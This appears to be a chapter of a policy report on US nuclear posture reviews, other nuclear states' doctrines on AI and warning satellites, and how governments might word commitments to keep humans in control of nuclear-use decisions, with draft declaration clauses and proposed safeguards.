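A review usually starts with an order from the president. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), Trump ordered his first review a week after taking office in January 2017. The Pentagon finished it about a year later. Congress can also require a review. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023) describes Biden's as "legislatively mandated", though the present administration has not produced a formal one.

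The Pentagon's under secretary for policy normally runs these reviews. According to a fact sheet summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Tidbits*, the Obama administration's review was meant to set deterrence policy for the next five to ten years and provide a basis for negotiating further cuts with Russia. The administration published it in April 2010, two days before the US and Russian presidents signed New START. The drafting had been contentious; the magazine relayed a Los Angeles Times report that officials in the Pentagon and other agencies thought the White House's planned cuts were too ambitious.

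A sentence about AI in a published review has little effect on what commanders do until someone carries it into the guidance for nuclear planning, the contracts for new equipment and the crews' instructions. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) sets out the steps for guidance and plans. The president approves employment guidance, which directs how the armed forces plan for nuclear use. The defence secretary then reviews and approves the plans, with advice from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officials, and lawyers check that the plans comply with the law of armed conflict. This can take years. Biden's 2022 review informed guidance that the Pentagon updated in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

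Reviews also shape budgets, but Congress decides what to fund. In 2022 the Pentagon cancelled a nuclear-armed cruise missile for the Navy that it had proposed in 2018, arguing that an existing low-yield warhead made it unnecessary. Congress funded the missile anyway. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Navy now plans to field it by 2032.

The people who run these reviews mostly specialise in nuclear forces. A Pentagon official named the policy office and US Strategic Command as the leads for the 2026 review, but not the State Department, whose diplomats negotiate arms control, or the Pentagon's AI office, or the Space Force. The drafters may well consult all three, but an office that comments on a draft has less influence than one that writes it. A planner at Strategic Command will naturally ask whether new software helps an order get through,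 while a negotiator would also ask whether the United States could accept the same software in a Russian command centre.

### What the 2018 and 2022 reviews covered

Both reviews discussed command systems at some length. They treated AI and satellites mainly as matters of American equipment and said little about rules for other states.

| Subject | 2018 review | 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on command and warning systems | Named as possible grounds for considering nuclear use | Not named; a "narrow range" of grave non-nuclear attacks could still qualify |
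| NC3 | Modernise it and protect it from cyber and space threats | The same, with protection from electromagnetic pulse added |
| AI | New decision-support technology, with no rule for AI | Decision-support technology again, plus a human "in the loop" |
| Space | A domain in which rivals are becoming more aggressive | A domain that needs tougher systems and lacks agreed norms |
| Arms control | Open to talks "if conditions permit" | Ready to negotiate a replacement for New START |

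The 2018 review was unusually specific about attacks on command systems. The United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include significant non-nuclear attacks. *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the review's examples, which include attacks on the "nuclear forces, their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities" of the United States or its allies. The 2022 review dropped the examples and referred to a "narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". A Chinese officer who read both texts could not tell whether the Pentagon had changed its policy on attacks that disable American warning satellites or only the wording.

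The explicit threat in the 2018 wording makes an attacker less likely to overlook a warning satellite's nuclear role, as happens in the incidental attacks Acton describes. But the Pentagon did not define "significant", so nobody outside it knew whether ten minutes of jamming would qualify. Rivals would also find it hard to believe that the United States would use nuclear weapons in response to jamming that killed nobody. If a rival doubted the threat and attacked anyway, the president would be under pressure to carry it out. Telling rivals which systems are dangerous to attack is useful, but it does not require a nuclear threat.

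The 2022 review contains the better-known commitment on AI, although it doesn't mention AI by name. The Pentagon promised human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it could extend the promise beyond the launch crew to the warning centre and the staff who draft options. How much a person must do to satisfy the promise is a separate problem.

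The sentence ends a paragraph that mainly defends keeping land-based missiles on alert. The review denies relying on launch under attack, although it keeps the ability to do it, and says that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for full deliberation". If that is right, a president would seldom need software that saves two or three minutes. This would be a good argument for introducing AI into warning systems slowly, though the review does not make it.

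The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised much the same decision-support technology as the 2022 review, which it described as better information display and data analysis. Two administrations that disagreed about much else both backed the kind of tool that could narrow a president's options. Neither explained publicly how the Pentagon would test it.

The 2022 posture review promised guidelines for managing escalation, including "defenses that reduce first mover advantages in cyber and space". A state has a first-mover advantage in space when its enemy relies so heavily on a few vulnerable satellites that striking them early would be worthwhile. The review also acknowledged that cyber and space lacked "established norms of behavior", but its arms control chapter proposed none. The closest it came was to mention limits on "possibly non-nuclear strategic capabilities" and to list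 "emerging technologies" among the subjects to discuss with China. An official could base a proposal on either phrase, but would have to write it from scratch.

### The smaller review of 2026

On 3 March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators that he did not plan a formal posture review because the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "was very good". Two days later, he told a House committee that his team would focus on "a few problems that I can't get into in open setting", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

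*Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reports that later that month Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary, called the work a "nuclear strategy review". He told Congress that it would examine how to deter Russia and China together, how fast modernisation was going and whether the planned forces were sufficient. He also described work on more options for regional nuclear war, using existing warheads and platforms. Creedon, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's nuclear review*, called it a "close hold mini review", and several of them had recommended a review of this kind.

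By August the regional options had become its main theme. Colby told a Strategic Command conference in Omaha that presidents needed limited options they might rationally choose, since threatening to "blow up the world" over a regional dispute was not plausible. He also said the Pentagon would not release the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), and it has not been published. Two Democratic senators demanded in late November that the Pentagon drop its plans for tactical weapons, but they were still responding to what *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) called a "reported" push.

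Officials have not named AI or attacks on satellites among the review's subjects, though either might be one of the problems that Colby would not discuss publicly. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, came closest to doing so in August, when he described a range of responses from "exquisite non-kinetic capability" through conventional weapons to limited nuclear use. Non-kinetic capabilities could include cyber attacks and satellite jamming. If Correll meant those, the United States is planning to use counterspace weapons early in an escalation that might end in nuclear use, which is where Acton thinks the danger lies.

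The review could change that danger even without mentioning satellites. NBC News reported that it would put less emphasis on damage limitation. In Acton's account, damage limitation gives Washington a reason to act early if it starts losing satellites, so a government that had given up on it would have less reason to hurry. The United States has probably not gone that far. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that it was putting off the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at once, and would probably keep some capability against each.

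An early end to damage limitation would reduce one cause of entanglement, but more weapons for regional war would add to another. Correll said that a greater variety of launchers would create "ambiguity" about what the United States had in a region. He expects this to make an enemy more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and Kroenig and Massa's argument about mixed forces supports him. But an enemy that can't tell nuclear launchers from conventional ones may misread a conventional deployment. It may also attack communications that serve both kinds of launcher without knowing what it has hit.

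### What a secret review costs

A good reason for keeping a review secret is that officials can be franker about weak points in the warning system if rivals will not read it. Publication also does not guarantee that a review will deal with AI, as the 2022 text shows.

The most immediate drawback is confusion about what the United States has threatened. Colby and Correll both said that declaratory policy would not change. Colby had praised the 2018 version, in which an attack on warning systems could justify nuclear use. But the 2022 review replaced that version, according to the Congressional Research Service, and does not include that example. The promise of no change could refer to either version. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a great deal to a Chinese commander deciding whether to jam a warning satellite.

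It is also unclear whether the promise of human involvement still holds. It can lose force without the administration revoking it, because contractors and staff officers look to current guidance. If the new guidance omits the promise, outsiders may not find out. The executive branch must give Congress a summary of changes to employment guidance 60 days before they take effect, but the Arms Control Association (2026) expects the summary may be muted.

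Negotiators lose a text to work from. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* had to piece together the administration's position from the January defence strategy and officials' speeches. One official wanted a "new architecture" covering all Russian nuclear weapons. Colby said in Omaha that arms control had to evolve beyond treaties and that talks with China were still realistic, according to Defense Daily's *Colby*. These remarks leave room for agreements on AI or satellites, but they don't propose any.

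A classified review may also leak. George W. Bush's administration classified its 2001 review, but in March 2002 newspapers reported leaked extracts, including a list of seven countries against which the Pentagon wanted nuclear options. Officials then had to defend passages that most readers could not see in context.

An administration can make up for some of this without publishing a full review. The Pentagon sent Congress its classified 2022 review in March of that year but did not release the public version until 27 October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. By then the United States, Britain and France had promised human control in a joint paper for the NPT review conference, a commitment that took only a page of agreed language.

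### How Russia, China, Britain and France treat the same subjects

Russia makes the most explicit threat. Under the nuclear doctrine that President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, Russia may consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy acts against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Because theclause depends on the effect on Russian forces, it could cover a non-nuclear attack on a radar, a command post or a satellite control station. It permits a nuclear response but does not require one. The 2020 version of the doctrine, which had a similar clause, was in force when Ukraine struck Russian warning radars, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

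Under another clause of its doctrine, which has received less attention, Russia may consider nuclear use when it receives reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory. Somebody has to judge within minutes whether the information is reliable, and AI in a warning centre would influence that judgement. The doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president and does not mention AI.

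China's declared policy is simpler. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, with no exception for a conventional attack on its command system. But in its annual reports on Chinese military power, the Pentagon has judged that China would probably consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command and control. China has little reason to confirm or deny this, since confirming it would undo the promise and a convincing denial would make its command system safer to attack.

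Britain and France prefer ambiguity. British governments deliberately do not specify when, how or at what scale they would use nuclear weapons, and French presidents say they would defend "vital interests" without defining them. Neither government singles out attacks on warning systems in its main public statements. Both keep a missile submarine at sea at all times and do not depend on launching before an attack lands, so they would lose less than the United States or Russia if their warning failed. Britain would still be affected, because it shares American warning data and hosts one of the radars, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire.

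Britain made the earliest clear promise on AI. In a 2022 defence AI strategy, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, the government promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever AI it used in strategic systems. It also encouraged other nuclear-armed states to do the same. France joined this commitment through the 2022 joint paper. In a November 2025 white paper, China said that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems must stay under human control.

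These promises cover different things, though they sound alike. A British prime minister could keep political control over the weapons while software filtered all the warning data. China's "ultimate responsibility" could mean that a person answers for a decision afterwards. Only the American and joint texts also cover the actions that inform a leader's choice. A negotiator who treats them as one promise may find, when someone tries to apply it, that the parties agreed on very little.

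Space is likely to cause more trouble. Russian doctrine lists the deployment of missile defences and strike weapons in space among the dangers that its nuclear forces are meant to deter. The United States is now funding space-based interceptors for its Golden Dome missile shield. Twelve companies competing to build them have passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests are due in 2027 and 2028, according to the Arms Control Association. If Washington proposes protection for warning satellites, Moscow will probably ask what happens to the interceptors. France, too, has planned since 2019 to defend its satellites actively.

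### What Congress can require

Congress can write policy that a review omits, most often in the annual defence authorisation act. It did so on AI in the act for fiscal 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The safeguards named in the act include the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision must require "positive human actions".

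A new administration cannot drop the statute simply by writing a different strategy, as it could with the 2022 review. But the statute covers less than the review did, because its examples concern only the steps from the president's order to the launch. They do not expressly include the information that leads a president to give the order, where the evidence on automation bias and on inconsistent advice from language models is most relevant. The statute is also a statement of policy, so members of Congress can cite it in a hearing, but it provides no test for whether particular software complies.

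Congress has stronger options. It can order a study, as it did in the act for fiscal 2022, or demand a report before a change takes effect, as it does for employment guidance. It can also withhold money until the Pentagon meets a condition. For AI, a useful condition would be that the Pentagon provide a classified list of every machine-learning tool that feeds into nuclear warning or planning, with test results for each. Members could then ask about a particular tool in a warning centre, instead of asking only whether humans remain in control, to which officials will answer yes.

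But Congress may not want restraint. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, as Liang described it in September, would authorise new air-launched and ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. These would go beyond the options Kadlec had said the Pentagon was studying, which relied on the existing stockpile and platforms. Provisions in such a draft can change or be dropped before both chambers agree on a final act, so an official who wants language on AI or satellites has to defend it until then.

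### Fail-safe reviews

A posture review sets out what a government wants its nuclear forces to do. A fail-safe review looks for ways those forces could be used by mistake or without authorization, such as a launch on a false alarm or a forged order. In 1990 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, set up an outside commission to carry out a fail-safe review, led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The Navy later fitted coded controls to its missile submarines, whose crews had until then been physically able to launch without a code from outside.

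Congress ordered another such study in the act for fiscal 2022. In its 2022 posture review, the Pentagon promised to commission an independent examination of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, NC3, and the attack warning and assessment system. That scope includes the warning satellites, and would include AI wherever it had become part of those systems.

To be useful here, a fail-safe review would have to test more than whether each part works. Reviewers would need to check how often two sensors make the same mistake when one model interprets both, and to run the warning centre with satellites missing or jammed. They would also need to find out who can update the software, what testing follows an update, and whether the written procedures allow an officer to reject the software's output. Most of these checks are ordinary engineering practice, but the system's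 owners seldom give outsiders access.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group co-founded by former senator Sam Nunn, has urged every nuclear-armed state to conduct its own review. The idea gained support in July 2026, when more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the Vatican's invitation. According to the Arms Control Association, their Rome Declaration recognised the need for such reviews to understand the vulnerabilities of nuclear forces.

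The proposal needs no negotiation. This is a great advantage because, as a Russian official told the newspaper *Kommersant* in August, Washington and Moscow were not in contact on nuclear arms control at all. A government examines its own secrets, fixes any problems it finds and tells others only that it has done so. Every government has an interest in doing this, because an accidental launch would probably bring retaliation on its own country.

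Outsiders cannot tell a serious posture review from one done for show. A government could appoint loyal officers, find nothing and claim credit. A review also covers only the state's own systems, so it would not stop that state from attacking another's satellites. Publishing the terms of reference would help a little, because other governments could see whether the reviewers had authority to examine AI, satellites and the links between them, without learning what they found.

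### Questions for a negotiating position

In 2018 the Pentagon wanted its review to put American negotiators "in a position to be listened to", as The Japan Times (2018) reported. The review's authors thought this depended on strong nuclear forces. Negotiators also need something to propose, and on AI and satellites a posture review would have to answer at least these questions:

1. **Which systems should others leave alone?** Protecting every military satellite would be easy to draft and impossible to sell. Protecting a short list means naming the satellites that matter most, some of which also support conventional war.

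2. **Which acts count as an attack?** The 2018 threat did not settle whether temporary jamming, a cyber intrusion or a close approach would qualify. A rival cannot avoid crossing a line that Washington has not drawn.

3. **Would the United States accept the same limits?** A promise to spare Russian and Chinese warning systems would rule out some American war plans. If Strategic Command will not give those up, negotiators need to know before they make the offer.

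4. **Which uses of AI would it give up, and which would it tolerate in a rival?** Banning a machine from launching weapons costs little, because no government is known to want one. A limit on AI that interprets warning data would cost more, and could block software that reduces false alarms.

5. **What evidence would it show, and what would it accept?** A government that refuses to describe how it tests its own warning software can hardly demand a description from China.

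6. **What is it prepared to trade?** Russia is likely to raise space-based interceptors, and China may ask for a promise of no first use. A review that treats both as closed subjects should say what else is on offer.

7. **What will it do alone?** Washington could conduct a fail-safe review, renew its promise of human involvement or separate nuclear from conventional communications without waiting for anyone. It may still prefer to hold back some of these steps as bargaining chips, but it would then be accepting a risk to its own forces in the meantime.

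## Writing a rule on human control of nuclear decisions

A promise of human control is probably the easiest step a government can take alone, and seven nuclear-armed states have already made one. They often describe it as keeping a human "in the loop", a phrase from debates about conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition from a 2012 Pentagon text. A human is in the loop if an operator must select the target and authorise the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. A fully automated system needs no human in either role.

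The difference between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop matters most when the operator does nothing, because the attack then goes ahead only if the human is on the loop. People who are confused, cut off or out of time often do nothing, so a drafter can test any wording by asking what would happen if the operator did not act.

### What governments have promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in August 2022. In a joint paper for the NPT review conference, they committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning centre and the leader's staff, as in the 2022 posture review. But no state has fully spelled out which actions are critical, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in the SIPRI report *Pragmatic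 Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. A government could decide that filtering infrared data is not critical, because a crew looks at the result.

The Trump administration renewed the American version of the promise in May 2026, in its report to the review conference, so it is still declared policy. But the new wording omits "all actions critical to". The administration now promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, without specifying how many of the steps need one.

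Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a diplomatic gain, because China had until then resisted saying so publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. But both governments would keep the promise even if software detected an attack, judged it genuine, wrote the briefing and drafted the options, as long as a leader gave the order.

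The most recent agreement is known only from an American official's account. On 20 November 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

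Bessent's version covers more than the Lima statement because it includes conventional war, where an attack on a radar or satellite could start the escalation that Acton describes. But it requires less of the human, since an officer who starts a program in the morning is "involved" in everything it does until evening. Jamming a warning satellite for ten minutes might also not count as a "major" action. Diplomats can't base much on a television interview, but they can ask their Chinese counterparts to write down what they think the leaders agreed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

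Russia accepts the principle of human control over nuclear decisions but objects to most of the terms used to describe it. In its report to the 2026 review conference, it said that human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, with strict oversight by the country's top leaders. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations on military AI, it opposed putting "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. That same month, Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, said in an interview quoted by Su and colleagues that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He said the technology had not been fully studied, so his position could change.

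| Promise | What needs a human | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, August 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, where the government considers them critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Russia, May 2026 | A "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons | Unclear |
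| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Military decisions by AI, or "major" military actions | Only if software that warns or advises counts as deciding |

India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control over decisions on nuclear use. Israel and North Korea have made no comparable promise.

### Which decisions, and what the person must be able to do

The narrowest rule would require human control only over the order to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States have already agreed on this, and Russia could probably sign such a rule without changing anything. A broader rule would also cover carrying out the order, including the checks that it is genuine, as the American defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 does. Extending the rule to warning and advice would be harder, because armed forces want to use AI there.

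Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues for going that far. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026), he distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. He thinks the worst risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe but has no authority over the weapons. A rule about authority alone would not cover such software.

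The drafter of a rule has to decide what a person must be able to do at each stage, because no rule can require the same human role at all of them. Machines have processed sensor data for decades, and no crew could inspect every infrared image by eye.

Talks on conventional autonomous weapons offer a starting point. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report listing what states think human operators need. Operators should have enough information about the weapon and the situation to comply with international law. They should also be able to exercise judgement, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt the system or switch it off. Nuclear warning and advice need a slightly different list.

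To understand a warning, a crew needs to know what data the software used, what data was missing and how the software has performed in similar conditions, but not how a neural network arrived at its answer. If two satellites have stopped transmitting, for instance, the screen should show that the estimate is based on fewer sensors.

The crew must also have a way to check the software's conclusions, because an officer who sees only a conclusion cannot tell whether it is correct. Access to the original sensor data helps, as does a colleague who has studied the data without seeing the software's answer. Asking officers to record their own judgement first would offer only limited protection. In the West Point experiment on automation bias, the cadets gave their own answer before receiving advice, and some still switched to a wrong one.

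A useful rule would require procedures that treat rejecting the software's rating of an alarm as a normal part of the crew's job and let the crew tell senior commanders why they rejected it. If the written procedure requires the crew to pass on every alarm that the software rates above 95%, the officer on duty has no say in whether those alarms go forward.

Time to decide is the hardest condition to guarantee because it depends on the flight time of the missiles. As long as the plan is to launch before the warheads land, no declaration can give an American president more than about ten minutes. But a rule can forbid any procedure under which silence counts as approval when time runs out.

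### Hard cases

Suppose an AI ranks the options for a nuclear response and a president chooses from the list. The Lima statement would allow this. The 2022 promise might not, but a government could argue that the staff who hand over the list provide the human involvement. Banning such software outright would be hard to justify. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that it should be compared with the rushed process presidents have now, and that more AI support could improve that process. This is a good argument in principle, but the public evidence doesn't yet support it. The language models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their advice when asked the same question again, which would make their rankings a poor guide. A rule could allow the software to describe the consequences of options that people had written in peacetime, without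 letting it rank or remove any. The list would always have to include waiting and calling the other leader.

An AI summary that is the leader's only source of information is more dangerous, and all the existing promises would probably permit it. The leader would decide freely, but only on the basis of what the software had included. A drafter might require a second source, but reports from five agencies count as one source if the same model wrote them all from the same data. The rule should therefore require that the leader be briefed directly by at least one person who has examined evidence that the model did not select or summarise.

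Suppose a president approves a strike on mobile missile launchers, the launchers move, and software chooses new aiming points. The Lima statement would not forbid this, because the president decided to use nuclear weapons. But under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, nobody is in the loop for the new targets, because no operator selected them. The new location might also be next to a town. Using the UN list, the president could approve particular targets within a fixed area and for a fixed time, and any target outside those limits would need a new order. Software could still assign a spare missile to an approved target if the first one failed. Daryl Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, goes further in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, proposing to keep AI out of choosing targets altogether, both in war plans and after a nuclear war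 has begun.

The last case is a system that passes on launch authority if a country's leaders are dead, as the Soviet Perimeter system did. Perimeter entered service in the mid-1980s. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes it, partly from the account of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. Leaders could switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation, and for a loss of contact with the military leadership. If it found both, a small crew in a deep bunker would receive the authority to launch. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet leaders considered but rejected a fully automatic version. Karakaev said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

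Perimeter was meant to let leaders wait out a doubtful warning, trusting that the country would retaliate even if the warning proved true and they died. The participants in ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* argue that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Russia would probably not accept a rule that banned all such systems, and the ban might also push Russian leaders towards launching earlier.

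But the arrangement depends on a machine correctly detecting whether the leaders are dead. Jamming, a cyber attack or the loss of communications satellites could cut off contact with them while they were still alive. Perimeter also checked for nuclear explosions, which made a mistake less likely. A modern version might replace these fixed checks with a model that estimates the chance that the leaders are dead, and neither the Lima statement nor Russia's promise clearly rules that out. The officers in the bunker would still make the final decision, but nearly all their information would come from the machine. A workable rule would allow a transfer of authority to named people if a leader had ordered it in advance, the order expired after a set time, and the recipients could refuse. It would not allow a machine-learning estimate to trigger the transfer.

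### Safeguards that would put the principle into practice

Kimball mainly proposes that nuclear-armed states build automated barriers, or "firebreaks", into their command systems to block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation that a human had not approved. Kimball also wants AI that supports early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority, so that a person would have to carry information between the two. This separation would prevent a software fault or an intruder from setting off a launch directly, but it would not stop a person who believed a false warning from giving a genuine order.

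Armed forces will worry that a barrier might block a real order. An enemy might try to trigger the barrier. Engineers could reduce this risk by building it from simple parts that check for a valid human authorisation and nothing else. An AI that judged whether an order seemed wise would be much worse, because it would give software a veto over the president.

Independent confirmation helps guard against false warnings. According to Su and colleagues, American officials use "launch under attack" to mean a launch after several independent sensors have detected the attack. A rule could turn this practice into a shared commitment, but it would have to require independent software as well as independent sensors. As the earlier worked example showed, agreement between radar and satellites may mean little if one model interprets the data from both. Separate models would help only if different teams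 built them using different training data.

Standards for testing would make it possible to check whether the separation worked. Su and colleagues suggest that regulators could set stricter standards for nuclear-related AI even in classified settings, much as the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets duties according to risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command lead work on a common American framework.

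Any such standard runs into a statistical problem. In the worked example, even one false double alarm in a million hours was too many. Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below that level. If the test produces no false double alarms, the number of hours $n$ it must run follows from

$$e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } n \approx 3 \text{ million hours}$$

That is about 340 years. A thousand simulated copies of the system could complete the test in four months, but the result would be only as good as the simulation. In principle, each major software update would also require a new test. It is therefore much easier to show through testing that a system is bad than that it is safe, which is a strong reason to keep a simpler warning channel without machine learning.

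Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism, like the one AI companies promised in Seoul in 2024 for models whose risks became intolerable. Switching off the AI in a warning centre during a crisis could leave the crew unable to tell whether an attack was under way, so the centre would need a manual backup that crews practised using.

Another approach is to ban particular functions. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. They say nobody is thought to operate such weapons yet. The nearest candidate is Poseidon, an underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing to carry a nuclear weapon. The ban might have to cover every vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a government could otherwise label its system conventional. The ban's scope would also depend heavily on how it defined "autonomous". According to Breaking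 Defense, China tends to use the word only for weapons that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off. Under that definition, the ban would not cover a nuclear-armed drone that chose its own target if it had an off switch.

In July 2026 Nobel laureates and other experts included several of these ideas in the Rome Declaration, which the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) sets out in full. They declared that no machine should ever have the final say over a nuclear launch, and called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. They also wanted nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions and move away from launch on warning.

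"Reckless" would be a poor word for a treaty, because every government thinks its own programme is careful. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* reports that participants repeatedly discussed what meaningful human control could mean when AI affects the information people receive. Its passage on alert levels and decision time is more useful to a drafter, because it deals with the one condition that better software can barely improve. Experts at an earlier assembly in Chicago had also discussed longer decision times, along with two-person rules, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). A two-person rule in a warning centre would require two officers to confirm an attack separately, but this would add little if both were looking at the same AI output.

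A joint declaration that drew on these proposals might read:

> 1. Only a person may order the use of nuclear weapons. No automated system may originate such an order or change its targets beyond the limits that person has set.
> 2. No automated system may treat the absence of a human response as approval.
> 3. A warning centre may report an attack as confirmed only if sensors of two different kinds have detected it and no single piece of software has interpreted the data from both.
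> 4. Software may mark a warning as doubtful but may not hide it from the crew.
> 5. A leader considering nuclear use must hear from a person who has examined evidence that no AI system selected or summarised.
> 6. Nothing in this declaration makes the use of nuclear weapons lawful or acceptable.

The third clause limits what a crew may report but leaves the president free to act. If it forbade a launch without double confirmation, an enemy could stop the other side from launching on warning by destroying its satellites, which would make the satellites a more attractive target.

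### Statement, declaration or treaty

A government can issue a unilateral statement within weeks and word it as precisely as it likes. A statement can also lead other states to follow. American officials publicly asked China and Russia to match the American promise (Thubron, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*), and China later did so in part. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) gives five principles for the use of AI in nuclear matters. One is that international limits on AI are difficult to verify, and another is to manage the risks through self-imposed limits. Such limits make sense even if no rival adopts them, because a state's own false alarm endangers its own people. However, the next government can withdraw a unilateral statement, or leave it in place and stop applying it.

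A joint declaration gives officials on both sides the same wording to argue about, but that wording tends to be limited to what both can accept. Two years before its Lima statement with China, the United States had promised human involvement in "informing" decisions, but the statement did not include that phrase. Drafters should therefore make clear that a narrow joint text does not replace broader national promises.

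Governments without nuclear weapons can also object. An early draft of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, launched in 2023, included the sentence on human control of nuclear use. According to Su and colleagues, it was removed after officials from non-nuclear states questioned it. In closed meetings, these officials worried that the sentence might seem to legitimise nuclear use as long as a human made the decision. The sixth clause above is meant to address that worry. Nuclear-armed states would give up little by accepting it, although some might resist the word "lawful", because they do not accept that nuclear use is always illegal.

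Kimball prefers a binding agreement, arguing that national policies are too easy to change. A treaty would survive a change of government better, and domestic officials could cite it when a contractor proposed a shortcut. It would also need definitions that hold up in a legal dispute, and Russia's objections matter most there. The clauses above avoid the terms Russia dislikes by describing what people and machines may do. This might satisfy Russia if its concern is about legal clarity. Better wording won't help if Russia wants to keep its options open for military advantage, as some analysts quoted by Su and colleagues believe.

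It makes sense to start with a national statement that includes the operational detail, then seek a joint declaration on the first two clauses and negotiate the others separately. If states waited for a treaty, no rule would cover warning and advice during the years when armed forces are choosing their software.

### Objections

Critics say that a rule on human control forbids only what nobody plans to do, and on launch decisions they are largely right. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to share the power to launch, and that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission holds it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, conceded that neither the United States nor China had been about to hand control to AI. He called the Lima statement "a good place to start", according to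 The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

Forbidding something nobody wants still has some value, since governments find it easier to give up a weapon before they have built it. A leader who fears losing contact with their nuclear forces may also want more automation in ten years than today. The greater danger is that governments will sign the easy promise and consider the matter closed. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warned that none of the main initiatives dealt adequately with AI that supports decisions. A commentary in War on the Rocks argued that keeping AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches. The objection is therefore a good reason to extend the rule to AI used for warning and advice, where it would forbid things armed forces might otherwise do.

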